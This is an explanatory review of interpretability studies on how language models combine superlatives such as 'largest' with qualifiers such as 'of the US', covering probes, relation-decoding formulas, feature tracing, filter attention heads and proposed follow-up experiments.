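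### Can a direction change its meaning?

These experiments all depend on a direction having the same meaning wherever the probe is used. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for factuality does not always keep its meaning. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones. When they then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the direction flipped and the probe classified false answers as true.

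This first probe may only have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which produced a probe that worked in both settings. They then tested it during longer conversations, including one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe kept working on general science questions but flipped again on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

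Replaying a scripted conversation had a similar effect to having the model write the conversation itself. When the script had two models arguing about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. After stories that were clearly fiction, it moved much less. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion version, so it may be a bigger problem in stronger models. The researchers tested only a few conversations, though, and didn't establish that the model uses this direction to answer.

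Heights might be more stable, since few conversations give a model a reason to treat low mountains as high. But some tests of superlatives do, for example by asking the model to imagine that Mount Foraker is 6,500 m high or by insisting on a false answer. A height probe trained on isolated names could misread the hidden states in such a conversation, so the researcher should retest it there, both on Foraker and on mountains whose heights the conversation hasn't changed.

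## How does a model combine "largest" with "of the US"?

To use an ordered scale for a superlative, a model has to pick the right end of the scale and limit the choice to the right set. It might do this with general parts, such as one internal state for "largest" that works for cities, lakes and companies, and another for "of the US". Or it might treat "largest city of" as a single label and look up the entry for the US, much as it would for "capital of".

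### Is there a reusable "largest"?

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models get from a name to a fact about it. Take a prompt that asks for the largest city of France. Let s be the hidden state at "France" partway through the model, and o the final hidden state, from which the model produces its answer. Many layers lie between the two, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

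o ≈ βWs + b

W is a grid of weights, b is a fixed list of numbers, and β is a scaling factor. For each relation, the researchers estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affected o. They then tested the formula on new names. Its faithfulness is how often it gave the same answer as the full model. They also used the formula in reverse to calculate how to change s so that the model would give a different chosen answer, and counted how often this worked.

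These are some of the results for GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative, such as "large" to "largest" | 93% | 99% |
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

The first row is about word forms. A model can learn that "largest" is the superlative of "large" without being able to find the largest item in a set.

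The high score in the second row, which involves a superlative with a qualifier, doesn't show that GPT-J compares cities. The early layers may have already added "Paris" to the hidden state for "France", along with many other things associated with the country. W would then only have to pick out the part of the hidden state that holds the largest city, just as it would for the capital, which involves no comparison. The formula also covers only one relation. To show that "largest" has its own representation, a researcher would need to find something that the formulas for largest city, largest lake and largest company share, and that the formula for the capital lacks. Hernandez and colleagues list numerical relations among those they didn't test.

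Their scoring would also be unreliable for mountains. It counts only the first word-piece of each answer, and the names of Whitney, Rainier, Foraker and Saint Elias usually begin with "Mount". A model could get a full score for "Mount" without having identified a particular mountain.

A follow-up gives more direct evidence of lookup. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B with neutral prompts such as "France is known for". They used the hidden state at the country's name to rank every word-piece the model could produce. The country's largest city typically came about sixth or seventh, although the prompt didn't mention cities or size. So for well-known countries, the hidden state already ranks the answer highly when the prompt hasn't asked for it. Across 28 relations, the better this neutral ranking did,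 the more faithful the formula tended to be (a correlation of 0.74).

The largest city is often also the capital, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the model has stored. Rohweder and colleagues therefore collected 31 countries where the two differ. For nine of them, OLMo named the same city as both the capital and the largest city. In eight of these cases, including Liechtenstein and the Philippines, that city was the capital. We would expect this from a model that relies on the strongest association between a country and a city, but OLMo may simply not have known the populations.

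OLMo answered both questions correctly for the other 22 countries, but the formula recovered only 12 of the 22 largest cities and 12 of the 22 capitals. Some of the formula's mistakes were famous cities with a connection to the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco. The formula did better on the nine countries from the original dataset (seven right for each relation) than on the 13 countries that appear less often in text (five right for each). The full model must therefore do something for the less familiar countries that the formula does not capture. It could be comparing cities or looking up the answer in a more complicated way.

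### Operations that work on different words

A model can have an internal state for an operation, separate from the word it applies to. The best example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, each become active on a particular kind of text, often text about a single concept. The researchers then traced which features affected which others.

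"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Separate groups of features corresponded to the operation (finding an opposite), the word "small", and the language, and the researchers could change each group separately. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and added "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Switching from opposites to synonyms required unnaturally strong activations, about four times the normal level.

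If a model represented "largest" as separate parts for "most" and "large", swapping "most" for "least" should turn the largest lake into the smallest lake, and the same swap should work for states and companies. The experiment on opposites doesn't show this, because a model can memorise "small" and "large" as a fixed pair of words, whereas finding the smallest state also requires a set of states.

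The tracing method also misses some effects because it treats attention as fixed. The "opposite" features influenced the answer partly by changing where the model directed its attention, and the method couldn't show this step. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes.

A feature's label may not show whether the feature represents "largest". For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as "superlatives related to size and rank". This feature makes "largest" more probable, but also "superpower", "export", "industrial" and "agricultural". It may have more to do with sentences about the world's largest economies than with the idea of being largest.

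Another GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia has two labels, one for superlatives and one for the word "the". The example texts fit the second label better. The feature is active on "the" in "Yellowstone has the world's largest collection of geysers", but it is almost as active on "the" in "has the right to appeal", which contains no superlative. In most of the examples, "the" follows a form of "have", where superlatives are common. The feature raises the probability of "largest", "widest" and "highest", but it raises the probability of "same" more.

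Labels like these usually summarise the texts that activate a feature, so even an accurate label wouldn't show what the model uses the feature for. A feature that was active on every superlative could help the model choose the largest item, or only help it predict that a noun comes next. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress the feature and check whether the model starts naming the wrong city or only makes more grammatical errors.

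### How the qualifier reaches the answer

To see what happens to "of the US", it helps to follow how a model recalls a simple fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this for GPT-J and a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". They found three steps:

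1. The early layers enrich the hidden state at the end of the subject's name with many facts and associations. In later layers, nearly half of the 50 words that the researchers could most easily read from it were related to the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the final word-piece.
3. Attention then extracts the requested fact from the subject's hidden state.

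The researchers tested these steps by switching off parts of the model. Turning off a block of early MLPs (the small neural networks within the layers) removed about 88% of the related words from the subject's hidden state. Stopping the final word-piece from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers.

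The third step selects the answer from many candidate words. When attention extracted the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's hidden state.

In "The largest city of the US is", the natural subject is "the US". On this account, the model adds New York, Washington, dollars and other associations to the hidden state at "US", then uses "largest city" to extract one of them. "Of the US" would work as it does in "the capital of the US", because no step forms a set of cities or ranks them.

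However, Geva and colleagues used only prompts that test a single stored fact and that the models answered correctly. Models could work differently when a question compares the members of an obscure set. Where facts are stored also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that facts in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention than in the MLPs.

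Word order offers a way to test this. In the prompt "In the US, the largest city is", the hidden state at "US" can't include anything from "largest city", which comes later. If a model still extracts New York from that hidden state, it must have stored New York there regardless of which words followed.

### Adding up votes

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several parts of a model each add to the scores of many possible answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. The evidence comes mainly from Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. This process is messier than the three steps suggest, in which a model finds one fact and ignores the others.

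Some of these parts are attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", certain heads respond mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads respond mainly to "country" and raise the scores of Italy, Spain and many other countries, almost regardless of which landmark the prompt names. A few heads do both. The MLPs also raise the scores of many countries at once. All these contributions add to the score of "Italy", so its total is the highest even if no single part would have ranked it first.

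Chughtai and colleagues use a simple task, checking whether a number is divisible by 6, to explain why adding can be enough. A number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and then 1.5 is subtracted. The total is above zero only if both conditions hold.

The same process can promote irrelevant answers. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still raises the score of "basketball", because it responds to the name regardless of the question.

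In a hypothetical example, one part of the model responds to "largest city" and makes big, famous cities more likely answers. Another part responds to the country and makes anything associated with it more likely.

| Question | Candidate | Points from "largest city" | Points from the country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city of the US? | **New York** | 5 | 4 | **9** |
| | Los Angeles | 4 | 3 | 7 |
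| | Tokyo | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| | dollar | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest city of Switzerland? | **Geneva** | 3 | 4 | **7** |
| | Zurich | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | Tokyo | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| | chocolate | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The model uses the same method for both countries, but it gets the US right and Switzerland wrong. Zurich has about twice as many people as Geneva, but the model picks Geneva because, in this example, Geneva is better known and gets more points for being a famous city. Both "largest city" and "of Switzerland" still affect the result, which is why Geneva scores higher than Tokyo or chocolate.

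A stored fact could correct the mistake. If another part of the model linked Switzerland and "largest city" directly to Zurich and added two points to its score, Zurich would win by 8 to 7. The model would give the right answer for both countries without comparing any populations.

But adding votes can also be a genuine way to work out a superlative. Suppose that the points from "largest city" rise with a city's population, and that every city in the country gets the same bonus B:

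score(x) = size(x) + B if x is in the country

score(x) = size(x) if it is not

If B is larger than any difference in size, every city in the country scores higher than every city outside it, and the largest city in the country gets the highest score. A language model already picks its answer from the highest scores at the end of its computation, so it wouldn't need a separate mechanism to find the maximum. Zurich would have the highest score in the table if the first column were based on population instead of fame.

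Even if a model adds votes for each city, whether it represents "largest" depends on what determines those votes. Researchers could measure how strongly the parts of the model that respond to "largest city" support each of a few hundred cities, then check whether this support increases with population among equally famous cities. For "smallest city", support should decrease with population. "Second-largest city" is a harder test, because scoring cities by size and picking the highest score would still give the largest city.

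Chughtai and colleagues studied the points that cities received from "has the capital city", rather than from superlatives. Some cities consistently got more points than others, and the pattern barely changed with the country in the prompt. The scheme requires a fixed ranking like this, though a ranking for capitals has no reason to follow size. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They also found preliminary signs that in larger models, the points from the relation (here, "has the capital city") depend more on the subject (the country).

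Rohweder and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to the question. In the formula βWs + b, the constant b is the same for every country, and only the first term depends on the country in the prompt. These two terms are like the two columns of points. The researchers combined the country term from the "largest city" formula with the constant from the "capital" formula. This mixture still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original "capital" formula. The opposite mixture produced 8 of the 22 largest cities, compared with 12 for the original "largest city" formula. The constants alone produced no correct answers.

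In these 22 countries, the capital isn't the largest city, so the choice between the two must depend heavily on the constant. To give the right answers, the same constant for "largest city" has to favour Toronto over Ottawa for Canada and Istanbul over Ankara for Turkey. It could do this by favouring large cities in general, business centres, or cities that aren't capitals. Testing it on several non-capital cities of different sizes in each country would help to separate these explanations.

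### Does the model attend to the qualifier?

A model can use "of the US" only if information from those words reaches the answer. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, studied this flow of information in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They treat a question as a list of constraints that the answer must meet. For example, a request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award has two constraints, and a film by that director without the award meets only the first. "The largest city of the US" fits this description only partly, because we can check whether a city is in the US without considering other cities, but we have to compare it with them to tell whether it is the largest.

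Researchers measured how much attention carried from the constraint's words to the final word-piece. In questions about basketball players' birth years, for example, the constraint was the player's name. The models were right more often when attention carried more. On questions that only the larger models answered correctly, attention also tended to carry more in those models than in the smaller ones.

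The researchers built a tool that uses attention to predict whether an answer will meet each constraint, and tested it on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. It predicted errors about as well as the model's confidence did, and could do so halfway through the model's layers, before the model had produced an answer.

The simplest interpretation is that models make mistakes when they neglect part of the question. A model that answers "Denali" when asked for the highest mountain of the contiguous US may have taken little information from "contiguous". But Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that attention to a player's name predicted how famous the player was, with a correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models, and that the models were better at questions about famous players. Weak attention may therefore be a sign that the model has little information about an obscure name, in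 which case more attention would not help.

Geva and colleagues' method of blocking attention could separate these explanations. A researcher could take a model that correctly answers "Mount Whitney" and block attention to "contiguous" in a few layers at a time. If the answer changes to "Denali", the model was using the word to exclude Alaska. If it changes to "Everest" or "Chicago", the intervention has probably removed more than the qualifier. Strengthening attention to "contiguous" in a model that answers "Denali" would show whether the model made the mistake because it neglected the word.

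### Qualifiers inside qualifiers

A model may have to work out what a qualifier refers to before using it. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it could identify Texas and then find its capital, Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the right answer, but it could do so without identifying Texas, because a text that mentions Dallas, "state" and "capital" together may well mention Austin too.

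Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the same model. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path ran alongside this one. To check that the Texas step mattered, the researchers suppressed groups of features and observed the output:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the features for Dallas | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
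| Suppress the features for producing a capital | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most informative because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain it. The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland, so the original prompt still contained "Dallas" when the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement also worked with some places that aren't US states, but those required a stronger intervention.

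This is good evidence that a model can work out a qualifier and then use it as a separate, replaceable part. But it is only one example in one model, and the second step is looking up a capital. A further test could use "the largest city of the state containing Dallas", where the answer is Houston. Replacing Texas with California inside the model should change the answer to Los Angeles. That result would show that "largest city" takes its comparison set from the state rather than from the word "Dallas", but not whether the model compares cities.

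*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang et al., 2024) tested whether such silent steps are common, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It found substantial evidence that models internally identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they then used this to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second. The results also varied a lot with the type of question.

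*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) suggested a reason. Models often identify the singer in their early layers, but the second lookup starts later, and by then the model may be past the layers that hold the needed fact. Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to do the second lookup. This could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers, though that figure is generous because a question counted as corrected if any of many combinations of layers worked. The result fits what Wang and colleagues found in their small transformer.

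By 2026 the limit was much less severe, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra could answer many questions of this kind without writing out any reasoning. Those tests measured only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the newer models follow the same internal path as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for Dallas or rely more on memorised combinations.

### Filtering a list

The clearest evidence of a reusable qualifier comes from questions that list the possible answers. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 70B on short lists, asking it, for example, to find the fruit. The paper identifies a small group of attention heads that pick out the items meeting a condition, whatever the condition is.

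An attention head compares a query from the current word-piece with a key from each earlier word-piece, and collects information mostly from the word-pieces whose keys match best. In these filter heads, the query at the end of the prompt represents the condition ("is a fruit"), and the keys represent what each item is.

To test this, the researchers saved the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into another prompt, which had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The model then usually chose the fruit from the new list. They also tried other kinds of condition, using the same heads that they had found with object types:

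| Condition | Model chose the item that met the inserted condition |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The landmark condition is almost the same as "of the US". It depends on which country each landmark is in, and adding text that prompted the model to recall such facts improved results for landmarks and nationalities by about 10 points. So these heads can apply a geographic qualifier to remembered facts, although less reliably than they find a fruit.

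Several other results suggest that the query holds the condition rather than a particular answer. The query still worked when the first list had contained no fruit (80% success), and it worked across languages and list formats. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model choose an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle, with 65% success. When the researchers also swapped the keys of two items in the second list, the model chose the wrong item 78% of the time, as the matching account predicts.

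The model also depends on these heads, which make up fewer than 2% of its total. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on prompts that asked for one matching item, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Accuracy on counting questions fell only to about 90%, so the model must have another way to count.

None of the six tasks asked for the largest or smallest item, but two asked for the first or last item that met a condition. "The last fruit in the list" is a kind of superlative, with position as its dimension. Disabling the filter heads reduced accuracy on these two tasks to 13% and 9%. The queries from these tasks did not transfer well to the others. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the condition is mixed with information about the task. For superlatives, this would mean that "of the US" and "highest" share a single internal state,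 which is possible even in a model that uses both correctly.

The mechanism changes when the question comes before the list. The model then appears to check each item as it reads it and mark those that match. With this order, inserting the queries had almost no effect, but moving the mark to a different item made the model choose that item, even though it met neither the original condition nor the inserted one.

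Marking items in this way is easier for a qualifier than for a superlative. A model can mark Denali as being in the US without using the rest of the list, but it can't mark Denali as the highest mountain until it has processed all the others. It could instead mark each mountain that is higher than every earlier one, then choose the last marked mountain. This would give the right answer, and researchers could test for this method by checking whether a mountain's mark depends on the mountains before it.

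### Filtering and then finding the maximum

A full account of "the highest mountain of the US" would trace how a model recalls where several mountains are, keeps the American ones, recalls their heights and selects the highest. None of these experiments does this. Sen Sharma and colleagues show models filtering items, but not comparing their sizes. El-Shangiti and colleagues show that models use an ordered scale to compare two remembered birth years, but without a qualifier. Hernandez and colleagues study a real superlative, but their formula works equally well for a lookup. The experiments also used different models, so any one model may not have all the parts.

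A researcher could try to join the parts by starting with a list. Suppose the prompt names Denali, Mount Whitney, the Matterhorn, Dufourspitze, Everest and Annapurna in random order, gives no heights, and then asks for the highest one in the US. Dufourspitze is higher than the Matterhorn but much less famous. If the model has separate parts for the qualifier and the superlative, changing them inside the model should have these effects:

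| Change to the hidden states | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| None | Denali |
| Replace "in the US" with "in Switzerland" | Dufourspitze |
| Replace "highest" with "lowest" | Mount Whitney |
| Make both replacements | The Matterhorn |
| Raise Mount Whitney's height above Denali's | Mount Whitney |

The prediction for the double replacement is the hardest to meet, because the model would have to answer a question that appears nowhere in the prompt. If only the first replacement failed, and the model answered "the Matterhorn", it would be filtering by country but choosing by fame.

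The experiment is harder without the list. "What is the highest mountain of the US?" contains no mountain names, so filter heads would have no items to attend to. The candidates might exist only as scores for possible answers. Researchers could track those scores through the layers to see whether the scores for American mountains rise together, then separate in order of height. States would be easier to study, because "most populous" and "least populous" should put the same 50 names in opposite orders. The researchers would need to score each full name, because "New" could begin New York, New Jersey, New Mexico or New Hampshire.
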